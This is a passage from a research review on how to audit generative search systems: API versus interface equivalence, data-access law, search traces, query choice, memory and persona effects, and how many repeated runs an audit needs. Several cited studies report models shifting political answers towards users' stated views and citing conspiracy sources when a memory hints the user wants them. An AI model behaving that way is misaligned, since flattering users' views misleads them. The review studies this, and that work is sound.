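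An audit through an API is useful to the public only if the API behaves like the product that people use. SerpApi, a commercial service, collects Google's own results page, including the AI Overview, and returns it as structured data. The Gemini API, by contrast, gives access to a model with a search tool. This is not the system behind AI Overviews, and it may not be the one in the Gemini app either.

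The same query run twice in the same browser returns different results, so an auditor has to look for differences larger than that noise, as Hannak and colleagues did for personalisation. The auditor sends the same queries at the same moment through the user's interface and the API, twice through each, and computes three average similarities: S_UU between the two interface runs, S_AA between the two API runs, and S_UA between one run of each.

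Grossman and colleagues did this for SerpApi with 100 queries. One of them ran the queries by hand on a laptop, in a Chrome browser signed in to Google, while SerpApi ran them with a desktop setting from two cities. They compared the lists of sources by RBO:

| | AI Overviews | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| API and API (S_AA) | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Manual and API (S_UA) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Manual and manual (S_UU) | 0.73 | 0.89 |

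They concluded that SerpApi is a fair stand-in for a real user, since its results are about as close to the manual results as the manual results are to each other. For AI Overviews, both figures are 0.67.

That comparison sets a fairly easy test, however, because an API whose results jump around will have a low S_AA, which is easy for S_UA to match. If the two routes really drew their results in the same way, all three figures would be equal apart from chance. A stricter measure is therefore:

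D = (S_UU + S_AA) / 2 − S_UA

D should be close to zero when the routes are equivalent. Here it is 0.03 for AI Overviews and 0.06 for ranked results. These small differences may have mundane causes, such as the signed-in account or the two cities. The sample also came from a single person's browser. SerpApi looks good enough for comparing average lists of sources, but the manual runs agreed with each other more than the API runs did, which matters to an auditor studying how consistent the results are for one person.

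Auditors need to choose their settings as carefully as their API, because simulating the wrong device could introduce a bigger error than the API itself. In a separate test by Grossman and colleagues, changing the city barely affected the sources of AI Overviews, as rank-biased overlap (RBO) fell from 0.69 to 0.68. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer lowered it to 0.53.

A match on sources doesn't guarantee a match on anything else. Auditors would have to repeat the three-way comparison for the wording of answers and for activation, and do so for each product. Strauss and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2025 models visited extra websites in the interface, which suggests that the API would have failed such a test on the search trace, regardless of the quality of its answers.

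### The law on scraping

SerpApi's customers include academic auditors, so its legal troubles affect them too. Google sued SerpApi under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Google argued that SerpApi had bypassed its anti-scraping system to copy and resell search results. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in July 2026. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, the judge ruled that Google had not plausibly alleged that its system operated with the authority of the content's copyright owners. Southern (2026) reported in August, in *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*, that Google had then added content licensing terms to its complaint. The court ruled against Google a second time, and Schwartz (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Google Loses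 Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, that Google had 21 days to amend its complaint again.

Academic crawlers, like those of commercial resellers, disguise themselves. The one that Xu and colleagues built removed the marker that identifies an automated browser. A win for Google could have put such research at risk if the court had treated this kind of disguise as bypassing an access control.

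The dismissals SerpApi has won so far concern copyright, and a company can still forbid automated collection in its terms of service. Li and Sinnamon typed their queries by hand in 2023 for that reason. A researcher who breaks such terms could lose an account halfway through a study, even if nobody sues. Collecting by hand avoids this problem but yields far less data, and both methods capture only what is listed in the browser column of the table.

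### Access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides a way to get data that isn't visible in a browser. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google and Bing were the only search engines designated under these rules until 31 August 2026, when the European Commission added ChatGPT. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission has not designated Perplexity.

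ChatGPT fits the category awkwardly. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users, and that many chats involve no search. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess anyway, but this is unsettled. The question matters for audits because deciding whether to search is a step in the pipeline. If the law covered only answers that followed a search, researchers would have no right to data on the questions for which ChatGPT should have searched but didn't.

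Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Google Search, which is already designated as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the European Commission to assess both under the DSA after newspaper publishers complained that the features threatened media pluralism (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026).

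Under the Act, large services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties. The auditors have access that outsiders lack, so they could in principle inspect the last column of the table. But their task is to judge compliance, and a company could follow every procedure while its answers about weedkiller remained wrong. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment itself should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, because the Act names media pluralism as something to protect.

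Article 40 gives researchers two rights of access to data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface, and is open to researchers at non-profit organisations. Paragraph 4 covers internal data and requires official vetting. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS on how vetting works in practice. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but they must be free of commercial interests and show that the data bears on a systemic risk and isn't publicly available by other means. They also need plans for data protection and security, and must apply separately for each platform. The regulator in the company's home country, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

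Researchers have to request data they have never seen. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial. Researchers requesting search traces would have to guess what the company records, then explain why, for example, the pages that an AI Overview retrieved but didn't cite matter to media pluralism. Researchers have also asked for records of A/B tests, which would remove one of the oldest sources of noise in search audits. Companies also dispute what data counts as public. A ranked list or a chatbot's answer exists only once somebody asks for it, so there may be no collection of public answers to hand over.

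Bruns reports that regulators had not approved a single request for internal data by mid-September 2026. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch had filed one of the first requests the week the rules took effect. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using vetted access for this work, but the group's own account mentions only a request, and Bruns's report suggests that it was still waiting. The right to access exists in law, but for now an auditor can't plan a study around it.

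A different EU law, the Digital Markets Act, has already forced Google to make some data available. *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* (Southern, 2026) lists ranking, query, click and view data among the material on offer. But *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that the law requires Google to share this data with competing search engines, to promote competition. The law does not give researchers a similar right to the data.

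### What the UK requires of Google

In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose specific rules on the company. The CMA has since used that power twice on matters that affect generative search.

The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, dated 3 June 2026, requires Google to let websites keep their content out of its generated answers without losing their place in the ranked results. Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and must publicly explain how it uses web content and measures the factuality of its answers. Publishers are entitled to detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months for controls over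 individual pages.

Each publisher receives these figures only for its own pages, so no outsider receives the full set. But the notice defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, which seems to include a university with a website. Auditors could perhaps learn something from the figures for their own pages, or persuade a group of publishers to pool their figures.

A second rule, in the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* of 17 June 2026, takes effect six months later. It covers how Google ranks results in AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as on the ordinary results page. Google must use objective criteria, treat its own services like those of other companies, and ignore whether a publisher advertises with it or has opted out of generated answers. New features are exempt from the requirement on Google's own services for up to six months. Outsiders can test some of this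 with the older methods, for example by tracking whether websites fall in the ranked results after opting out.

The notice period may be the most useful part for auditors. Google must give at least 30 business days' warning of ranking changes that publishers could respond to, and at least 15 business days' warning of other significant changes that it can explain. Auditors could then collect answers before and after a change instead of discovering it halfway through a study. The rule may not cover replacing one Gemini model with another, because the definition refers to ranking criteria, policies and procedures, and a new model might change every answer without changing any of those.

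Neither rule requires Google to disclose a search trace. A publisher may learn how many people clicked on its article, but not how often the system retrieved the article and cited someone else.

### Should companies release search traces?

Strauss and colleagues propose that every provider return a trace with each answer, in a common format built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each retrieved page would carry an identifier and a relevance score from the retriever, and would keep both as the system reranked the pages and wrote the answer. Anyone who received the answer could then list the retrieved pages, see which ones the system cited, and check whether it passed over any with high scores.

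The identifier would typically be a hash, a short code computed from a web address or a file. Nobody can turn the code back into the text, so a company could release the hash without republishing copyrighted work. A publisher could count its pages by hashing the addresses of its own articles and looking for matches. But a hashed address doesn't record which version of a page the system retrieved or which paragraph reached the generator. In the weedkiller case, an auditor would want to know whether the system passed on the veterinary page's warning or only its introduction. The scores would also be hard to compare between companies, because different retrievers calculate them differently.

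Disclosure appears to require little technical work, since existing tools already record most of this information inside companies. The objections are more about how others would use it. Strauss and colleagues suspect that developers will hesitate without protection from liability. If a dog died, for example, the owner's lawyer could use a trace showing that the system had retrieved a warning and left it out of the answer. A newspaper could also use a trace in a copyright dispute.

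Platforms have also argued against the DSA's access rules on the grounds that their data is sensitive and researchers can't be trusted with it. Bruns notes that the same companies regularly sell such data. Privacy is a real concern for logs of other people's searches, but much less so for a trace of the auditor's own question, which reveals nothing about any other user.

Manipulation is a more serious worry, because publishing a relevance score for every page would let spammers see which edits worked. There is some evidence that generated answers are hard to game this way. When Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages to appeal more to language models, without changing any facts, the pages rose by only about 0.02 places in a ranking of five. But the models already had the pages in their context, so the result is weak evidence about whether spammers could use published scores to get a page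 retrieved in the first place.

That concern applies mainly to the scores. A company could publish the queries and the list of retrieved pages, and show the scores only to regulators or vetted researchers. Auditors could still calculate the attribution gap and tell whether the warnings about weedkiller had reached the system.

A standard format would not stop a company from removing parts of the trace before releasing it. To catch this, someone would have to compare a sample of released traces with the company's internal logs, and outsiders can't do that. The independent auditors that the DSA already requires could do it if the Commission or the companies made it part of their job.

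## How do the choice of questions and the earlier conversation affect an audit?

Even a complete search trace covers only the questions the auditor asked. In audits of ranked results, the choice of questions mostly set the topic, because an engine returns links for nearly every query. AI Overviews appear for only some queries, so the questions also determine how many generated answers the auditor can examine. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently depending on what the user said earlier, which a list of questions doesn't capture.

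### Which queries get an AI Overview?

Two large audits of AI Overviews give very different pictures of how common they are:

| Queries | Audit | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending searches, March–April 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Those worded as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
| Those not worded as questions | Xu and colleagues | 9.5% |
| Those about politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
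| Representative searches, December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Trending searches, December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |

Xu and colleagues took their 55,393 queries from Google Trends, a public list of currently popular searches. Grossman and colleagues took the 5,000 queries they used for their 51.5% figure from ORCAS, a public collection of real users' searches.

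The two teams roughly agree about trending searches, so most of the gap between 13.7% and 51.5% probably comes from the choice of queries. Just over half of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran were about sport, where overviews appeared 9.8% of the time. Without sport, their overall rate would have been 17.8%. Only 7.6% of their queries were questions, and the overall rate is an average weighted by that share:

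0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% = 13.7%

If half of the queries had been questions, the same behaviour by Google would have produced a rate of 37%.

Phrasing a search as a question seems to matter less than the gap between 64.7% and 9.5% suggests. Grossman and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 questions as keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share with an overview fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. People who type questions probably tend to want explanations and settled facts, and searches for these produce overviews however they are worded.

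Trending searches also get few overviews because they are new. In the December data, overviews appeared for 4.8% of searches that had started trending in the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Google withholds overviews while sources disagree, and one of their queries shows why it might. Hours before a boxing match, "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" produced an overview that named Paul as the winner. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said he had won. The query's wording may have contributed, since it presupposes that the fight is over, but one query isn't enough to establish that.

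However, novelty alone doesn't determine how often overviews appear. Xu and colleagues found more overviews than usual on two of their busiest days: 22.3% on 16 March, when people were searching for the Oscars, and 32.1% on 2 April, around the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Both events were scheduled well in advance, so the web already had plenty of background material, which may explain the higher rates.

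Both politics figures could be accurate, although they seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues read their 7.5% as consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. That is weak evidence of caution, because the rate for sport was not much higher and the rate for health, which is surely sensitive, was 26.6%. The politicians question is a full sentence asking for a short biography, and both features favour an overview. A system that ignored whether a topic was political could perhaps have produced both numbers.

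An Australian study makes this harder to settle. Shir Weinbrand, a PhD student, analysed more than 17,000 Google result pages from April to June 2025. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), nearly half of the political and news searches produced an overview. Some of the others displayed a notice that no overview was available, most often for political figures and sensitive topics. These results are hard to reconcile with the 93.8% rate for searches about American politicians half a year later. Google may have relaxed its rules or may treat the two countries differently, or the queries' wording may explain the gap. The three audits didn't use a common set of queries, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

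Wording also complicates comparisons between products. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes an election audit that sent long, conversational questions to chatbots and short queries to search engines. This approach is realistic, but a difference in the results could come from the wording as easily as from the product. An auditor who has time should send both the long and short versions to both types of product.

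To test how leading wording affects results, an auditor needs queries that differ in slant and little else. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast cancer misinformation in TikTok's search, used a language model to write 84 queries, 14 for each of six conditions. The researchers gave the model 1,155 post titles from a Reddit forum as examples of how people write about the disease, and checked the queries by hand. The same design would work for generative search.

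### Which error rate answers which question?

An auditor can check only the answers that a system chose to give. This creates a selection problem, because those questions may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 queries to two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 600 | 100 |
| Share of shown answers that are wrong | 5% | 20% |
| Wrong answers shown | 30 | 20 |
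| Wrong answers per query | 3% | 2% |

Someone looking at an answer and wondering whether to trust it needs the error rate among shown answers, and by that measure A is four times better. A regulator who wants to know how many wrong answers reach the public needs the rate per query, and by that measure B is better. The two are linked by activation:

P(wrong answer shown) = P(answer shown) × P(wrong | answer shown)

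Neither rate shows which system has the better generator. Suppose 25 of A's 30 errors were on the 100 queries that B also answered. A was then wrong on 25% of those queries and B on 20%. A's overall error rate was only 5% because it also answered 500 other queries and was wrong on just 1% of them. An auditor comparing generators should use the queries that both systems answered, or make both answer every query if the settings allow it.

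For chatbots, the equivalent of activation is the decision to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 opening messages from real users to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3 ran a web search for 14% of the messages, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 58%, Grok 4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%.

A language model then rated the factual accuracy of each answer on a scale up to five. GPT-5.3 searched on harder questions, so its answers averaged lower when it searched (3.50) than when it didn't (3.97). When the researchers switched search off and resent the messages that had led it to search, the average fell from 3.50 to 2.81, so searching had helped. For Claude, switching search off raised the score slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, so a system that searches more often isn't necessarily more accurate.

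### How much do earlier messages change the answer?

An audit that opens a new session for every question measures p(y | q, h), the probability of answer y given question q and earlier conversation h, only when h is empty. Real users often continue a session instead. If a user could plausibly have sent any of ten messages at each of three earlier turns, one question has 1,000 possible histories, even before counting differences in the system's replies. No fixed list can cover them all, so auditors have to choose which histories to test.

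Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, estimated how much answers change when the earlier conversation is left out. Tannenbaum, who works at the AI search company Aiso, sampled 180 conversations, half from commercial records and half from PRISM, a public research dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message of each conversation in three conditions: with all the earlier turns, with none, and with a summary of them in up to 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for instance by recommending a different product.

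After weighting, answers with and without the earlier turns differed in this way in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). With the summary, this fell to 30.8%. The summary also reduced the gap in how well the answers met the user's request from 0.49 points to 0.01 on a four-point scale. So answers based on a shortened history can be about as good on average and still recommend different things.

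The 44.7% probably overestimates the effect of context. The model wrote only one answer per condition, so the experiment can't show how often two answers to the same full conversation would have differed by chance. The 13.9-point drop with the summary is better evidence, because chance affects both comparisons. The model also had no tools, so none of the differences came from retrieval.

Retrieval does depend on the conversation history, though. Amani and colleagues also studied logs donated by users. They traced about 80% of the terms in a chatbot's first search queries to the history and about 30% to the latest message (a term can come from both). Replaying only the last message would often send the retriever a different query.

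Earlier turns can also affect whether a system admits that it can't answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by keeping the last question fixed and placing up to eight others before it. When the earlier questions all had answers, GPT-4o mini got worse at declining to answer when it should. When none of them had answers, its performance held steady or improved slightly. If an auditor asks a list of questions in a single chat, their order can therefore affect the results.

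### What changes when the system knows who is asking?

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested the opinions that six models stated in 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view in small talk, asked a political question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and finally asked the model to guess the user's ideology. Each model had 50 conversations for each of the 25 combinations of topic and user.

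On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave most users a position and shifted it towards their views, while Gemma 4 never gave one. Claude Opus 4.8 answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six models took the same position regardless of who was asking. All six agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a control, so their restraint on the other topics was specific to politics.

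Auditors usually score a refusal at the midpoint of the scale, so a model that refuses everyone can have the same average as one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Timoneda avoided this by counting refusals as a separate outcome. In a comparison of two Grok releases, the newer one stopped accommodating liberals on abortion, a change that a single bias score would have missed. The study used APIs and locally run models, so the consumer apps could behave differently.

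Chatbots can also store facts about a user and reuse them in later conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether such memories change which sources a model cites. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results available for each question. In each trial, the model received either no memory or one of nine short ones. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

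A memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted citations politically to the right by about one source in every five answers. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and could have been due to chance. Neither the user's job nor a control memory about a houseplant made a clear difference.

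In one memory, the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory raised the share of answers citing an article with misinformation or a conspiracy theory by 6.3 percentage points on average, but that average describes none of the models well. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of answers, up from 24%, which accounts for five of the 6.3 points. The three OpenAI models never cited them. The mention of a theory may have mattered more than the distrust, since a model could take that mention as a sign that the user wanted such material.

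Testing with single-sentence memories may understate the effect of a real user's history. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a line about the user's background, such as dyslexia or leaving school at 15, raised the rate at which models left out important information by at most eight percentage points. A preference within a long memory raised it by 17 points for two of the models. For Gemini, even a long memory without such a preference raised the rate from 16% to 40%.

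Hagar held the search results constant, so that experiment shows only how memory affects the choice among them. In a deployed product, memory can also change what the system searches for. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use saved memories, such as the fact that a user is vegan, when it rewrites a question as a search query.

Monaco and colleagues measured this effect with buyer personas in their audit of Italian shopping questions. Each persona was three sentences placed before the question, giving the buyer's life stage, experience with the product and attitude to price. One persona described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. A second differed from it only in the sentence about price, and a third had the same sentence about price but a different life stage or experience.

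Adding a persona changed the search queries the most. In fashion, sport and travel, between 86% and 96% of searches for the two thrifty personas included a word about price, compared with 25% to 46% without a persona. The brands in the answers changed less. Without a persona, a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred. This advantage fell to 0.80 with the first persona and 0.85 with the second. The third persona's 0.89 wasn't clearly different from the result without a persona. When the researchers compared each engine and sector separately, only 12 of 36 differences were statistically significant.

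The sources of two answers for different personas also had a Jaccard similarity 0.07 to 0.08 lower than those of two answers for the same persona. Adjusting for differences in the search queries reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.035. This suggests that personas affect sources mainly by changing what the system searches for, which an experiment with fixed search results would miss.

### Where can auditors get realistic conversations?

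Scripted conversations, like Timoneda's, give the auditor the most control and are easy to repeat, but they fix only the user's side. Once two systems give different first replies, their contexts differ, and the next scripted line may not fit one of the replies. The auditor can solve this by scripting the system's replies too, but then the audit tests a conversation that the system would never have produced.

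In a simulation, a language model plays the user. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false claims in long conversations, this model reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up. The follow-ups fit the replies, but each system gets different questions, and all of the questions reflect the simulating model's tendencies. Every question also includes an added instruction to cite sources, which most people wouldn't type.

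Personas are cheaper still, and there is some evidence on how well they imitate real users. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts to the APIs, with and without three kinds of simulated user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but only 35% of the time in real accounts. Adding other people's old chats to the prompt produced less variety than real users got, while adding a written profile tended to produce more.

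Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalisation, but their design can't isolate its effect. A chat app has its own hidden instructions and settings, so even a new account might not have matched the API. Testing new accounts in the same apps would have given them a baseline like the one Hannak and colleagues used for Google. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used new ChatGPT accounts, one for a Republican persona, one for a Democrat and one with memory off. But it had only one account for each persona, so it can't separate the effect of politics from other differences between the accounts.

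Donated logs contain what people actually typed. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets users request a copy of their chats, which they can pass to researchers. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Amani and colleagues extended this collection to 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The exports include search queries and results as well as chat text, and such search records from the products themselves are rare. When ChatGPT searched, it retrieved an average of 43 links per message.

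Results from a controlled test can differ greatly from everyday use. Claude searched in 2.6% of the donated turns in these logs, compared with 83% of messages in the API test. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the logs include older models from a time when chatbots searched less, and the test used only opening messages. But neither is a safe estimate of how often Claude searches today.

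People who donate their data are rarely typical users, and privacy usually prevents researchers from publishing the data. Most collections come from Europe or the United States. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) is an exception, drawing on 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but they came from a site for paid online tasks and so may be unusually comfortable with technology.

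Public datasets avoid the problem of access. WildChat, the largest in common use, was collected on a separate website that gave people free use of GPT models if they agreed to share their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy users dominate the dataset, and that some users may have come because ChatGPT was banned in their country or to test the model's limits. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several may share. By that count it has fewer than two conversations per user, compared with about 460 per donor in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, so it is of little use for auditing memory. Its later data also has huge unexplained spikes in activity, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything after August 2024 from its main analysis.

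The most useful approach is probably to take histories from donated logs, remove personal details, and replay the histories with one feature changed. Using donated logs keeps the histories realistic, and changing only one feature lets auditors see what effect it had.

### Which claims about personalisation remain untested?

It is still unclear whether people with different search histories see different AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues used a new browser profile for every query and list personalisation among the questions they couldn't answer. Grossman and colleagues ran their signed-in check on only one person's account.

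None of these studies has shown that a real stored memory changes the evidence a deployed chatbot retrieves. OpenAI describes how this could happen, and Monaco and colleagues observed a similar effect with personas in the prompt. But Amani and colleagues did not examine memory in depth, and Hagar used single-sentence memories. A sentence about a favourite newspaper is a poor substitute for the possible sources listed in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, which include past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail that can hold years of email.

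The most far-reaching claim is that chatbots will gradually confine people to information they already agree with. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) raises this risk, and its analysis of donated ChatGPT logs found that the system, far more than the user, determines what goes into memory. This finding doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers become narrower over time. To test that, auditors would need to run matched accounts for months and include identical pairs to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

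## How many times must an audit ask the same question?

Generative search often gives different answers to the same question, even when it is submitted at the same moment from two accounts with identical settings. An auditor who asks once and gets bad advice about a weedkiller can't tell whether the system gives that advice in nearly every answer or in one out of fifty. Repeating the question would show how often it does, but each repeat takes time and money, and an auditor can often learn more by asking a new question instead.

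### What makes answers change?

An answer can change because the generator picks words partly at random, because the retriever returns different pages, or because the company sends the query to a different model or test version. Over weeks or months, companies also replace their models and website owners edit their pages. An auditor can separate these causes by holding as much as possible constant. If two simultaneous runs with the same settings differ, the cause is inside the company's system, whereas runs two months apart could differ for any of these reasons.

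Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, then repeated them with a different city or device. They also made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The table gives the average RBO (a similarity score for ranked lists) between the two lists of sources. They ran Gemini through its API, which has no setting for device or city.

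| | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Different city | 0.68 | – | 0.84 |
| Different device | 0.53 | – | 0.79 |
| Small edit to the query | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

AI Overviews from two identical runs agreed less with each other than ranked results from a phone did with those from a desktop computer. Grossman and colleagues attribute the large effect of device on overviews mainly to length, since overviews had on average 10.4 sources on phones and 9.4 on desktops. But one extra source at the end of a list would barely lower RBO, so Google probably also chooses or orders the sources differently on each device.

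The edits lowered agreement by 29% for AI Overviews, 14% for ranked results and 4% for Gemini. These percentages are approximate because the baseline comes from the 100-query test, not from repeats of the edited queries. Edits that changed an overview's sources more also tended to change its text more (correlation of 0.62).

An auditor can find out how much of the variation comes from random word choice by changing the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token. Kirsten and colleagues asked 209 yes-or-no questions, repeated them after five minutes and again after a day, and had a language model label each answer as yes, no or mixed. At temperature zero, the label changed within five minutes for 9% of questions with GPT-4o and optional search, 15% with Gemini and 27% with Sonar. At the default temperatures,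 it changed for 18%, 20% and 27%. Temperature zero therefore halved the changes for GPT-4o but made no difference for Sonar, whose default temperature is already low. The remaining changes must have had other causes, such as different retrieved pages or tiny numerical differences between servers.

AI Overviews have no temperature setting, so their two series were the same test run twice. The label changed for 17% of questions in one series and 11% in the other, which shows how imprecise a percentage from about 200 questions is. One overview correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, but five minutes later the overview for the same question said that it does. Labels would probably change less often for typical questions, because the researchers had selected questions that were hard for another model to decide.

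In the largest recent test of repeated questions, *Ask Again* (July 2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and the United States. They used the public websites without logging in and compared the items listed, such as board games. Two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time. ChatGPT answers had an average RBO of 0.73 with each other, which rose only to 0.82 when both answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites. The generator therefore seems to add variation of its own. This is not certain, because two answers can cite different pages on one website, and ChatGPT may have read pages that it didn't cite.

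### How much does time matter?

The sources that these systems cite seem to vary about as much within a day as from one day to the next. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity every day from January to March 2026. Depending on the subject, the average Jaccard similarity (the overlap between two sets) of the cited sources was between 0.34 and 0.42 from one day to the next, and between 0.32 and 0.43 for runs within 24 hours of each other. If edits to web pages or new models had caused most of the variation, the runs within a day should have been clearly more alike.

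In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), who works at the analytics company IQRush, checked cited pages for edits by saving their text each day and computing a checksum, a short code that changes when the text does. Most pages stayed the same while their share of citations rose and fell.

Neither study analysed AI Overviews, which may behave differently. In the test by Kirsten and colleagues, the overlap in wording between two overviews was about 0.5 after five minutes. After a day it had fallen to 0.36 in one series and 0.19 in the other, while it hardly changed for the other systems. Google may store an overview and reuse it for a while. If so, an auditor who asks the same question ten times in ten minutes could count the same answer several times, and should spread the runs over several days.

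Results change a lot when the gap between runs is longer. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their main experiment after about two months, AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages with the earlier run, compared with 45% for ranked results. The answers still covered almost the same share of relevant topics, but this is only partly reassuring. An answer can cover the same share while swapping topics, or discuss the same topics and reach the opposite conclusion.

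These studies' RBO scores can't be compared. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues gave more weight to the top of the list than Grossman and colleagues did. Schulte and colleagues counted everything beyond the end of the shorter list as disagreement, so two identical lists of five sources would score only 0.41. None of the tests covers Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which reached Google Search in November 2026, so an auditor of the current product needs new measurements of its variation.

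### How many runs does one question need?

Suppose that a system cites a certain veterinary page in a share p of its answers to the weedkiller question. After n independent runs, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.4, this gives:

| Runs | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.30 |
| 25 | ±0.19 |
| 100 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | ±0.05 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula is also crude for small samples, where the Wilson interval is more accurate. If the page appears in four of ten answers, the Wilson interval puts the true share between 17% and 69%. A page that never appears in ten runs could still be in as many as a quarter of all answers.

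Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question to track a brand and eight to track sources. They report a margin of ±0.16 for a brand after seven runs and ±0.12 after eight. These margins are much narrower than the formula suggests because they estimated the error by drawing seven or eight runs, without replacement, from a pool of only ten. By that method, the estimated error after ten runs would be zero. They acknowledge that their errors are a lower bound. Their figure for a single run implies a margin of about ±0.27 after seven independent runs and ±0.26 after eight. Getting the standard error below 0.10, their target, would take about 14 runs.

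The number of runs also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how often a small sample of runs identifies the item that a system most often puts first. When that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs almost always identified it. When the lead was ten points or less, eight runs identified it 51% of the time and 25 runs 60%. When the lead is that small, reporting how often each item comes first is more informative than naming a winner.

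The number of answers an audit needs depends on the system and the topic. Sielinski (2026), in *From Stochastic to Stable*, tested 30 combinations of system and topic against a fixed standard for a stable ranking of websites. Some met the standard after 40 answers and others never did. Sielinski advises choosing the sample size in advance, based on earlier measurements of the same system, rather than stopping when the margin of error looks small enough. The margins for OpenAI's search sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in, so an auditor who stopped at a narrow point would overstate the precision.

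### Why don't more runs replace more questions?

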